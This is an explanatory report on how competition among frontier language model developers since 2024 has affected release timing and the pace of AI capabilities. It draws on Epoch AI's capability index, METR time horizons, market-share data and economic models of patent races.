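# Competition among frontier language model developers since 2024 and its effect on the pace of AI capabilities

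## From one leading developer to several

Large language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They learn from very large amounts of text. The strongest now write software, prove theorems and carry out long tasks with little supervision, and only a few companies can afford to train them. One of these companies, OpenAI, released GPT-4 in March 2023. No other company had a model as good until March 2024, when Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff, released Claude 3. Since then, no model has remained the best for long.

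Models have also improved very quickly over this period, and this may be because companies work faster when they fear a rival will overtake them. If competition does speed up AI progress, it leaves researchers and governments less time to learn to control these systems.

### What it takes to build a frontier model

The *frontier* is the highest capability any model has reached by a given date, and a frontier model is at or close to it. A *developer* is a company that trains its own large language models. The term excludes the far larger number of companies that build products on other companies' models.

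*The Claude 3 Model Family*, the technical description Anthropic released with Claude 3, outlines a typical multi-stage training process and, as is also typical, gives little detail. The models first learned to predict words in a large body of public web pages, third-party data, material from paid contractors, and text that Anthropic had generated itself. Anthropic then trained them on human judgments of their answers, and used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to bring their behaviour into line with a written list of principles. The hardware came from the cloud businesses of Amazon and Google, although Google was already a direct competitor.

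A common measure of a training run's size is the number of arithmetic operations it performs. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the field, estimates 3.3 × 10²⁵ for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. A chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would need about 2,600 years to perform that many, so developers run ten thousand or more chips in parallel for months. Epoch AI estimates twice as many operations for OpenAI's GPT-5 and fifteen times as many for Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, but labels both estimates as speculative. Besides the final run, developers pay for the experiments that show what works and for the researchers who design them.

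Developers earn money back through subscriptions and usage charges. Anthropic sold access to Claude 3 through its own chatbot, through an interface that let other companies' software send requests, and through Amazon's and Google's clouds. For Opus, the largest version, it charged $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, where a token is a word or part of one. Some developers, including the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot, publish many of their models' *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone with enough hardware can run them. Whatever the business model, developers can't use a chip to train the next model while it is serving customers.

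### Two yardsticks

AI researchers test models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a score. Benchmarks wear out: once every leading model gets nearly everything right, the scores no longer separate them. Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to get round this. It pools more than 50 benchmarks and, as Epoch AI explains, fits an S-shaped curve to each. In symbols, the expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

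$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ the benchmark's difficulty, and $a_b$ how steeply scores climb as capability rises. One joint fit produces all of these numbers, and nobody sets the difficulties by hand. Because the sets of benchmarks overlap from model to model, the fit can place a model from 2023 and one from 2026 on the same scale even if they have no test in common.

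The ECI's scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI set it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150, and only differences between scores are meaningful. Scores also change slightly when Epoch AI refits the index with new data (Google's Gemini 3 Pro has scored both 154.0 and 153.4). For a study of rivalry, the most important weakness is that developers can tune their models to do well on benchmarks. Epoch AI acknowledges this and reports some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. A company that wants to be credited with the "best model in the world" has a reason to tune for benchmarks, so competition could raise ECI scores faster than it improves anything users would notice.

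The other measure comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems for risk. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with 50% success. METR hires skilled people to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. It then has the model attempt every task six times and fits a curve to the results. One way to write that curve is

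$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, and β sets how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. At *t = h* the chance is one half, so *h* is the time horizon. People often misread it as the time a model can work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rules that reading out: models usually finish a task several times faster than a person would. Nor does GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes mean an even chance on every task of about that length. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

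Individual horizon estimates are very imprecise because there are too few long tasks. METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 in January, but by May it was warning that estimates above 16 hours were still unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were "getting harder to measure".

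The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than the horizons themselves. METR's long-run estimate is one doubling every six to seven months. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in how long tasks take humans included. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Changes in the growth rate are harder to identify. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes barely differ in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains, and progress will seem to speed up while models cross the easier range.

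### Who has led

GPT-4 held first place on the ECI from 14 March 2023 until Claude 3 Opus passed it 352 days later. Epoch AI dates the change to 29 February 2024, the date in Claude 3 Opus's version number, but Anthropic released the model on 4 March.

Claude 3 was a family of three: Opus, the mid-sized Sonnet, and Haiku, which was small and cheap. All three could take in images as well as text. Anthropic wrote that Opus "sets a new standard on measures of reasoning, math, and coding", and published a long comparison with GPT-4 and Google's Gemini models. Some of its figures:

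| Test | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 86.8% | 86.4% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 61% | 52.9% |
| Python programming (HumanEval) | 84.9% | 67.0% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 50.4% | 35.7% |
| US bar exam, multiple choice | 85% | 75.7% |
| US law school admission test | 161 | 163 |

Most of the GPT-4 scores that Anthropic compared with Opus's were a year old. In a footnote to the mathematics and programming figures, Anthropic noted that researchers had reported higher scores for a newer version, GPT-4 Turbo. Opus therefore clearly beat the original GPT-4, but its lead over what OpenAI was selling by March 2024 was less clear. Its results were still strong enough to start an argument about whether Anthropic had earlier promised not to push the frontier forward.

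Anthropic took first place again that June with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In September OpenAI released the first *reasoning models*, o1-preview and o1-mini, trained largely by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. By Epoch AI's dates, o1-mini and then the full o1 kept OpenAI in first place for 194 consecutive days. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models between GPT-4 and June 2026, with a median of about seven weeks at the top. The leading company changed less often than the leading model, because OpenAI quite often replaced its own model in first place.

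Google ended that run in March 2025 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI retook the lead in April with o3, and Google led again in November with Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.4. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 passed it by 0.3 points 23 days later. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which scored 155.6 and 155.9. By June, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro was at 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 161.0, both with confidence intervals of about 158 to 170. Epoch AI treats any increase in the score, however small, as a change in the lead.

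Other developers mostly narrowed the gap without taking the lead. In July 2025, Grok 4 matched o3, which OpenAI had released three months earlier, but OpenAI was already selling the stronger o3-pro. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 14 points below o3 when both came out in April 2025; a year later, Meta's Muse Spark was about three points below the leader. DeepSeek's V3.2, released in December 2025, scored almost five points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet had ten months earlier, with roughly an eighth of the estimated training compute. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max scored 153.2 in May 2026, about the same as Gemini 3 Pro six months earlier.

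The gap between the leading developers narrowed further in the summer of 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) counted six developers with models scoring above 50 on the benchmarking company's own index in mid-July, up from two in early June. The top three models came from three different developers and scored within three points of one another, with Moonshot's Kimi K3 in third place.

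In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI are ahead of all other developers, but which of them is first depends on the test. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reported ECI scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, but Fable 5.1 led by three points on software engineering. In September Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Fable 5.1 first and GPT-6 Astra second, followed by the best models from Meta, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), Moonshot, the Chinese developer Z.AI, and Google. Both companies have since released successors, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 professional tasks but called it bad at software engineering. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested both models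 and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's own office. Although the two lead the ECI, neither met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee.

### What "faster" could mean

People who say that competition speeds up AI progress could mean three things. The first is a faster *release cadence*, which is how often a developer, or the industry as a whole, releases a new leading model. The other two are a faster *capability trend*, the rate at which the frontier rises, measured at either the *public frontier*, which counts only released models, or the *internal frontier*, which also counts unreleased ones.

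Developers can release models more often without capabilities improving any faster. A developer whose models gain 12 ECI points a year can release one large improvement or four small ones. Each new leader counts once, regardless of the size of its gain. GPT-5 Pro overtook GPT-5 by half a point in October 2025, and GPT-5.5 Pro overtook GPT-5.4 Pro by 3.4 points the following April.

The public frontier can likewise speed up when the internal one does not. Suppose a developer normally tests each finished model for six months before release, and pressure from rivals leads it to cut that to three over the course of a year. Customers see 15 months of progress in 12, so the public frontier advances 25% faster that year, although the company's internal models are improving at the same rate as before. Once the delay stops shrinking, the public frontier returns to its earlier pace. The internal frontier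 can also speed up without the public one if a developer accelerates its research and keeps the results in-house.

Outsiders rarely see a developer's most advanced internal models. The best recent account is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic opened much of its internal data to METR for the assessment, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The remaining evidence still shows that the estimated pace of progress depends on whether unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that public models alone are compatible with one sudden jump in 2026 and an otherwise unchanged rate. When Anthropic's unreleased models are included,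 that explanation no longer fits, and the estimated speed-up rises from about 1.7 times the earlier rate to about 1.9 times.

In all three senses, "competition speeds progress" is a counterfactual claim. It compares what happened with what would have happened without the rivals, which nobody can observe. The answer depends heavily on whether one imagines that OpenAI had no rivals, that there was one fewer competitor, or that all the same companies had agreed to limit their pace. Comparing GPT-4's year with the years after it is not an adequate substitute, because competition was not the only thing that changed and had already begun. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an acceleration in the ECI to April 2024, within weeks of Claude 3's release, but reasoning models arrived in the same period. During GPT-4's year, Google launched Gemini and Anthropic was building Claude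 3.

Rivalry could speed up AI progress in several ways. A developer may release a model early because it expects a competitor to launch. Investors may fund chips that they would not have funded for a company without rivals. Managers may move researchers and computing time from safety work to capabilities. Companies may learn methods by studying each other's products and hiring each other's staff, so that no developer has to discover everything for itself. Other forces slow progress. Rivals divide a limited supply of chips and skilled people, and secrecy makes them repeat one another's experiments. Price wars and customer demands leave fewer resources for research, quick imitation lowers the reward for inventing something first, and developers may decide to hold back, on their own or by agreement.

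## How a rival's release changes the timing of the next one

Training a frontier model takes months, so a developer that wants to respond to a rival's release within days or weeks has to use a model it has already trained, or nearly trained. It can launch that model earlier by cutting the time spent on further training and testing.

### Shipping now or later

Suppose a developer has a nearly finished model that is better than the one it sells. It can launch now and start earning from the improvement, or wait so that it can train the model further, test it for dangerous behaviour and find enough chips to serve it. Then a rival launches a model that beats the developer's current product, and customers start to leave.

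The revenue a developer loses by waiting depends on how fast its customers leave. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, measured this over 138 weeks between February 2024 and October 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software companies buy access to nearly every developer's models and can switch by changing one string in their code. When the models on offer change, about a third of the eventual shift in customers happens within three weeks and two thirds within about two months. A frontier model's share of revenue halves within twelve weeks of its initial ramp-up, and after a year about 4% of that share remains. Newer models from rivals take roughly four fifths of the lost share.

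Some customers switch models much more slowly than others. In programming, a frontier model loses half its share in nine weeks. In role-play that takes seven months, and in translation its share doesn't decline. Large companies with negotiated contracts don't buy through OpenRouter, and Zhang and colleagues expect them to switch more slowly too.

Their estimates also imply that a delay hurts a developer more when it is spent on testing than on training. In their model of demand, an advantage of one standard deviation in capability multiplies a model's share by about fifteen, and the frontier rises by about one standard deviation a year. On those figures, a finished model that sits in testing for three months while rivals keep advancing loses about half its odds of being chosen. If the developer instead spends the three months on training that keeps pace with the frontier, the model launches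 in the same relative position, and the developer loses only three months of sales. Developers therefore have the strongest commercial reason to shorten work that doesn't make the product more capable, including safety testing.

In this model of demand, a rival's launch makes an early release slightly less attractive. For example, three developers might each start with 27% of the market, roughly the position in early 2026, with the other 19% going to free and minor models. If one developer releases a model 0.3 standard deviations better than its last, which is about three and a half months of frontier progress, its share rises to 46%, a gain of 19 percentage points. If a rival has already made the same improvement, the developer's share has fallen to 20%, and its own release raises it only to 36%, a gain of 16 points.

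A developer in this position would rather sell its new model while its rivals' models are old, which gives it a reason to launch before a rival does but not to rush out a release afterwards. The arithmetic leaves out what a developer might lose with investors, recruits and the press if it visibly falls behind, and those losses could well make a quick response worthwhile.

### A game of release dates

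Zhang and colleagues first work out when a single developer should release if its rivals stand still. Its internal capability grows at a steady rate *g*, and each release has a fixed cost *F*, which covers evaluation, safety work and setting up the service. Write *G*(Δ) for the extra profit per year from launching a model that is Δ better than the one on sale. The developer should release when Δ reaches the threshold Δ* that solves

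$$g\,G'(\Delta^*) = r\,[\,G(\Delta^*) - rF\,]$$

where *r* is the interest rate. The left side is what the developer gains by letting the model improve a little longer. The right side is the return it gives up by not launching yet. The interval between releases is Δ*/*g*, and it gets longer as releases get more expensive. For a given threshold, it also gets shorter as internal progress speeds up, so frequent releases can be a result of faster progress as well as a possible cause.

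They then put two identical developers into a game. Each month, each one decides whether to pay for a release, which brings its product level with the research frontier, or to let its current model age. Customers divide between them according to the demand estimates. The results depend heavily on what a release costs:

| Cost of a release, as a share of the market's annual revenue | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1–3% | 4% | 6% |
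|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releases per developer per year | 6 | 4 | 4 | no stable answer | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Median months from a rival's release to one's own | 1 | 2 | 2 | – | 6 | 5 |
| Changes of lead per year | 12 | 8 | 8 | – | 3 | 2.4 |
| Releases per developer per year if the two maximised joint profit | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1.5–2 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

Comparing the first and last rows of results gives the effect of rivalry on release cadence. Competing developers release between 10% and 50% more often than a cartel of the same two companies would, and the difference is largest when releases are cheap. (A planner who also counted customers' benefits would release more often still.)

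The calculation finds one developer's best release rule given the other's, then the other's best rule given that one, and repeats until neither changes. When a release costs between 1% and 3% of revenue, the rules never stop changing. Zhang and colleagues explain similar behaviour in a version of the game with continuous investment. A developer that moves 0.3 standard deviations ahead of equal rivals gains 19 points of market share, but one that falls equally far behind loses only 13. When its rivals keep pace, a developer therefore does best either to leap ahead or to fall back and save the money, and either choice changes its rivals' best reply. The calculation covered only fixed rules, so it doesn't show that real companies would alternate between the two. But Zhang and colleagues put the real cost of a release at anywhere from a few tenths of a percent to a few percent of revenue, so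 the model gives no firm prediction over much of the plausible range.

The OpenRouter sales data offer a rough check. Anthropic earned more on the platform than any other developer in 106 of 116 weeks, and it released its frontier models a median of one week after a rival's. This is weak evidence of a fast reply, because Anthropic made only eight of these releases while other developers made 22 over the same period. Random release dates would have given a median gap of a little under four weeks, and with eight releases the difference could easily be luck. In the game, developers never release in the same month, but Anthropic and OpenAI launched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex on the same day.

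In the game, rivalry affects only when the two companies release their models. The research frontier advances at a fixed rate whatever they do, so the game can't be used to test whether competition makes AI improve faster.

### How often the lead changes

GPT-4 held the top position for 352 days, while the median since then has been about seven weeks, according to Epoch AI. This suggests that competition has become far more intense. There have been 17 leading models, not 17 changes between companies, although The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that the lead had "changed hands 17 times".

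Epoch AI's table of scores and release dates identifies 16 of the 17 models that took the lead. Eight took it from a different developer, and the other eight were OpenAI models that replaced OpenAI's own. The missing model is probably Claude Opus 4.6, which came out on the same day as GPT-5.3 Codex and scored 0.3 points lower. If it counts as having led for a few hours, ten models took the lead from a different developer and seven replaced one from the same developer.

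Counting by developer gives a very different picture from counting by model:

| Developer in the lead | From | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | 352 |
| Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | 72 |
| Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 194 |
| Google | 25 March 2025 | 22 |
| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 216 |
| Google | 18 November 2025 | 23 |
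| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 187 by mid-June 2026 |

OpenAI led on about four fifths of the days between the release of Claude 3 and mid-June 2026. Whenever another developer overtook it, OpenAI retook the lead within 12 weeks, and twice within about three.

GPT-4's lead may also look longer than it was because Epoch AI has no index scores for the preview versions of GPT-4 Turbo that OpenAI released in November 2023 and January 2024. If either was better than the original GPT-4, the original led for much less than a year, although OpenAI kept the lead with the newer model. Leads have not become steadily shorter since then. The first three after GPT-4 lasted 40, 34 and 38 days, less than the median for the whole period. When a new model took the lead, the median gain was only 1.6 points, while the confidence intervals around the leaders' scores span roughly seven to twelve points.

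Individual developers do release better models more often than they used to. One way to measure this is to count the days between a developer's successive best models, meaning those that outscored everything it had released before. These are the medians from Epoch AI's dates, sorted by the year of the later model:

| Developer | 2024 | 2025 | January to mid-June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 85 days | 61 days | 49 days |
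| Anthropic | 124 days | 75 days | 56 days |
| Google | 133 days | 68 days | 93 days (one interval) |

The longest waits between releases began in 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus came 233 days after Claude 2, and the first version of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo with a score came 392 days after GPT-4. At the other extreme, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 only 12 days after Claude Opus 4.8.

Other counts give a similar impression. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of AI-written code, lists 338 frontier and major open-weight releases between January 2025 and October 2026, or about 15 a month. Anthropic alone released new versions of Opus in February, April, May, July and September 2026. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates how benchmarks influence developers. To reflect a typical release cadence, it delays results on private benchmarks by three monthly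 rounds, a figure based on the release patterns of eight developers. Three months is somewhat longer than the 2025 medians in the table, but it is a simulation setting, not an estimate of how quickly developers react to one another.

### Four launches that followed a rival's

Nearly every launch now comes soon after a rival's. Zhang and colleagues found that the best-selling models of four developers each faced between 48 and 74 comparable releases from other companies over their lives, or more than one every two weeks. Anthropic, xAI, Moonshot, Alibaba, OpenAI and DeepSeek all released models between 16 and 24 April 2026, according to Epoch AI.

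This crowding makes it very hard to isolate the effect of any one release, even on sales. A model's revenue share fell by about 23% in the four weeks after a comparable rival release, but it also fell by about 21% in the rare four-week periods without one. The order of events is even weaker evidence that a rival's release changed a developer's launch date. Showing that would require a record of what the developer had planned before.

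OpenAI released a new GPT-4 Turbo 36 days after Anthropic launched Claude 3 in March 2024, and GPT-4o 34 days after that. Some commentators had forecast that Claude 3 wouldn't change OpenAI's plans, and the dates give little reason to doubt them. Before Claude 3, OpenAI had updated GPT-4 at intervals of 91, 146 and 80 days, and the new GPT-4 Turbo came 75 days after the previous update. GPT-4o arrived unusually soon, but it came out the day before Google released a new version of Gemini 1.5 Pro at its annual conference. If OpenAI was timing GPT-4o against anyone, Google is at least as likely a target as Anthropic. There is no documented change of plan, though the dates don't rule out that Claude 3 brought either launch forward by a few weeks.

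A week after DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised it on X and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". R1 scored 139.7 on the ECI, three points below OpenAI's o1, but its low price came as a shock. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares R1's $0.55 per million input tokens with $15 for o1-preview, about 27 times as much.

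OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January, 11 days after R1, but that was on schedule. OpenAI had announced the model in December for around the end of January, and on 17 January Altman had said it was about two weeks away. GPT-4.5 followed in late February and the full o3 in April. Altman didn't say which launches he meant to move, so there is no record of whether any did. R1's effect on what developers released is easier to see. Taboga notes that American developers answered R1 partly by publishing open-weight models of their own, and OpenAI did so in August, more than six months after R1.

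The evidence that a rival's release led to an earlier launch is best for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, five days after OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and it scored 3.6 points higher. At the start of December, the press reported that Altman had declared a "code red" in a memo to staff and told them to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and postpone other projects, including advertising. The Verge then reported that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.2 later in December but had brought it forward because of the competition. OpenAI released it on 11 December.

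Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, gave reporters a different account, saying that GPT-5.2 had been in the works for months and that the code red was not the reason for launching it that week. Both accounts can be mostly true. OpenAI must have trained most or all of the model before Gemini 3 appeared, but it may still have moved the launch date. If The Verge was right, the shift was at most about three weeks, since the original date was also in December. As part of the code red, OpenAI also moved staff from other products to ChatGPT. That could have a longer-lasting effect than the change in launch date, but making ChatGPT faster and more reliable is not the same as building a more capable frontier model.

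Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 within days. Taboga writes that American incumbents "responded with rapid product releases". Anthropic had a motive to respond, because K3 roughly matched Claude Opus 4.8 on Artificial Analysis' index and cost 35% less to run through the index's tests.

The only link between the two launches is still their order. Opus 4.8 came out on 28 May, so a late-July successor arrived after seven to nine weeks, and Anthropic's two previous Opus models had arrived after ten and six weeks. K3 was also less able to take customers from Anthropic in its first days than its scores suggest, because Moonshot didn't have the chips to meet demand and temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review that includes a dated list of models, records that Moonshot published the weights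 only later.

Releases clustered again from early September 2026. That month, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* dates DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash to 10 September and xAI's Grok 4.7 to 21 September. Each company could have been responding to a rival's recent launch, but none could have trained its model in response. At most, they changed the dates of launches they were already preparing.

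### What an earlier release does to the rate of progress

Suppose that a developer's best internal model improves by 15 ECI points a year, and that every release makes the current internal model public. On launch day the public has the best model there is. It then falls behind until the next launch. If launches are *T* days apart, and the developer spends τ days on final testing each time, the average lag between the public and internal frontiers is

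$$\text{average lag} = \tau + \frac{T}{2}$$

Now the developer cuts the interval from 90 days to 18 and leaves testing alone:

| | Every 90 days | Every 18 days |
|---|---|---|
| Releases per year | about 4 | about 20 |
| Gain per release | 3.7 points | 0.7 points |
| Average lag, beyond testing time | 45 days | 9 days |
| Average shortfall, beyond testing time | 1.8 points | 0.4 points |
| Rise in the public frontier per year, once the interval is constant | 15 points | 15 points |

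The public gets each level of capability about 36 days earlier on average, a gain of about 1.5 points. The gain occurs only once, as with a one-off cut in testing time. If the developer shortens the interval gradually over a year, the public frontier rises by about 16.5 points that year instead of 15, then returns to 15 points a year. Cutting a day from the interval moves the public frontier forward by half a day, compared with a full day for each day cut from testing.

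On the same assumption of 15 points a year, the actual changes in release frequency have had modest effects. Anthropic's median interval between releases fell from 124 days in 2024 to 56 in early 2026, which would bring its public models forward by 34 days, or about 1.4 points. By comparison, its best score rose by 31 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Fable 5. Even the drop from GPT-4's 352 days at the top to a median of 49 would account for only about 6 of the 35 points that the frontier gained from GPT-4 to GPT-5.5 Pro, and only if developers had steadily better unreleased models throughout GPT-4's year at the top.

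Early release can raise the slope only if it makes the internal frontier advance faster. It could do this through revenue, among other ways, because a developer that launches sooner earns sooner and can spend the money on chips and researchers. But most of the share that a new model gains on OpenRouter comes from other models, so one developer's extra revenue is largely another's loss. For the industry to do more research, earlier releases would have to bring in new customers or persuade existing ones to spend more. Releases also use up money and staff. If each costs 0.6% of the market's annual revenue, as in one version of the release game, four a year cost 2.4% and twenty cost 12%. At twenty a year, a developer could easily end up with less to spend on its next model.

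User data could have a more lasting effect. Users find faults and try tasks that a developer's own testers miss, and the developer can use what it learns in the next round of training. With a launch every 18 days, it can go through that cycle five times as often. Taboga counts proprietary user data among the advantages that protect large incumbents, but adds that this advantage may not last if competitors can cheaply train their own models on the outputs of the leading ones. A developer may also learn little more from twenty small releases than from four large ones, particularly if customers need weeks to adopt each model.

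An early launch may also make rivals work harder. If a competitor reacts by buying more chips or moving researchers onto its next model, the internal frontier could advance faster across the industry. But the competitor could instead invest less. In the version of Zhang and colleagues' model where developers choose how much to invest, a developer 0.3 standard deviations ahead invests enough to keep up with the frontier, while one equally far behind invests almost nothing.

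## What economic models of races predict about speed

Zhang and colleagues' game of release dates takes the pace of research as given. In other economic models, some nearly fifty years old, competition changes that pace. Several economists adapted these models to AI in 2025 and 2026. They disagree about whether an extra competitor speeds up research, mostly because they make different assumptions about prizes, resources and danger.

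### Racing for a single prize

In a patent race, several firms compete for one invention. The first to succeed wins a prize, and the rest get nothing. *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models *n* identical firms that each pay a sum *x* at the start for a research programme. This sum determines the success rate *h*(*x*), which is the chance per unit of time that the programme succeeds if it hasn't yet. Spending more raises the rate, eventually with diminishing returns.

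Write *V* for the value of the prize on the day someone wins it, *r* for the interest rate, and *a* for the sum of the rivals' success rates. A firm's expected profit is then

$$\frac{V\,h(x)}{a + h(x) + r} - x$$

The fraction is the value of the prize, reduced for the chance of losing and for the wait. The firm keeps spending until another dollar adds only a dollar to that fraction:

$$\frac{V\,h'(x)\,(a+r)}{(a+h(x)+r)^2} = 1$$

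Because the firms are identical, *a* = (*n* − 1)*h*. Together they succeed at the rate *nh*, so the expected wait for the invention is 1/(*nh*). Loury shows that once there are at least two firms, each new entrant leads the others to spend less, because their chance of winning has fallen. Under a mild stability condition, *nh* still rises, so the expected wait falls.

Changing one assumption reverses half of this result. In *Market Structure And Innovation* (Lee and Wilde, 1980), firms pay for research continuously and stop when any of them succeeds. A rival that might win first shortens the time a firm can expect to pay, so spending heavily is less of a commitment. Each firm now does more research when another joins the race, and the invention comes even earlier.

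As an example, suppose that the cost of research rises with the square of the success rate, that the interest rate is 10% a year, and that a firm without rivals would expect to need five years:

| | Success rate per firm, paying at the start | Expected wait | Success rate per firm, paying as it goes | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One firm | 0.20 a year | 5.0 years | 0.20 a year | 5.0 years |
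| Two firms | 0.21 | 2.4 | 0.29 | 1.7 |
| Three firms | 0.19 | 1.7 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| Four firms | 0.18 | 1.4 | 0.35 | 0.7 |
| Three programmes with one owner | 0.10 | 3.2 | 0.13 | 2.5 |

The last row separates the effect of having more programmes from the effect of competition between them. Three independent programmes will usually succeed sooner than one, even if a single owner runs them all. In Loury's version, having three programmes cuts the wait from 5 years to 3.2, and competition between them cuts it further to 1.7. What would have happened if OpenAI had had no rivals therefore depends on what the rivals' researchers and chips would have been doing instead.

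A large company could run several programmes itself. Sah and Stiglitz, in *The Invariance of R+D to the Number of Firms in the Industry*, found conditions under which total research doesn't depend on the number of firms, because a single firm takes on more projects. These conditions are strict. One is that a second success must be worth nothing to anyone. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of the field, doubts that one organisation can maintain as much variety as several. Intel, for example, tried to develop two competing microprocessor designs at once and gave one up because pursuing both was too difficult.

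Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, found that rivalry in research raises innovation, possibly beyond what is best for society, while rivalry in selling existing products lowers it. But Gilbert also describes a 1962 argument by Kenneth Arrow that favours competition. A monopolist gains less from inventing than a newcomer would, because its new product mostly replaces sales of its own old one. The argument is strongest when the new product makes the old one obsolete, which is fairly close to what happens with frontier models. During the year when GPT-4 was the leading model, a better OpenAI model would have taken many of its customers from GPT-4, though it might also have attracted new ones.

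In all of these models, one firm wins the race and can exclude the others. No AI developer has had anything like a patent on a level of capability, and rivals have usually matched each new leader within months. Gilbert describes another of Dasgupta and Stiglitz's models, in which firms without exclusive rights invest to make production cheaper, and each has to make the discovery for itself. As the number of firms grows, total research spending rises, but each firm achieves a smaller improvement. The industry pays for the same discovery many times over, so a larger research budget needn't mean faster progress.

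AI probably falls between the two cases. Zhang and colleagues estimate that being first pays well, but only for a short time. The longer a developer keeps earning money from a lead after rivals have matched it, the better the patent-race models fit.

### Head starts and rivals who give up

In Loury's race, a firm's success rate depends only on what it paid, so a firm that has searched for ten years is no closer to success than one that has just started. AI developers, by contrast, do build up an advantage in experience, data and models that help with the next round of research.

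In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues showed that a small lead can end a race. If discovery is certain once a firm's accumulated research passes a threshold, a firm that is slightly ahead can guarantee that it will win, so its rival drops out and the race becomes a monopoly. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (1985), Harris and Vickers found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and that competition affects it only in the first stage, if at all. When the winner behaves this way, having one or more rivals does not make the frontier advance faster. The result does not hold if a follower can leapfrog the leader, for example by making a lucky discovery.

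When the models include uncertainty, laggards stay in the race but slow down. In the main model of *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987), the leader works harder than the follower, and efforts rise as the gap closes. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) finds the same pattern in a two-stage race. These models imply that speed depends more on how close the leading companies are than on how many companies there are. If so, developers should have worked harder as the gap at the AI frontier narrowed since 2024.

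But the pattern doesn't always hold. Gilbert reports simulations by Ulrich Doraszelski in which a firm's past research continues to benefit it. The leader can then do less research and rely on what it already knows, while the follower often spends more to catch up.

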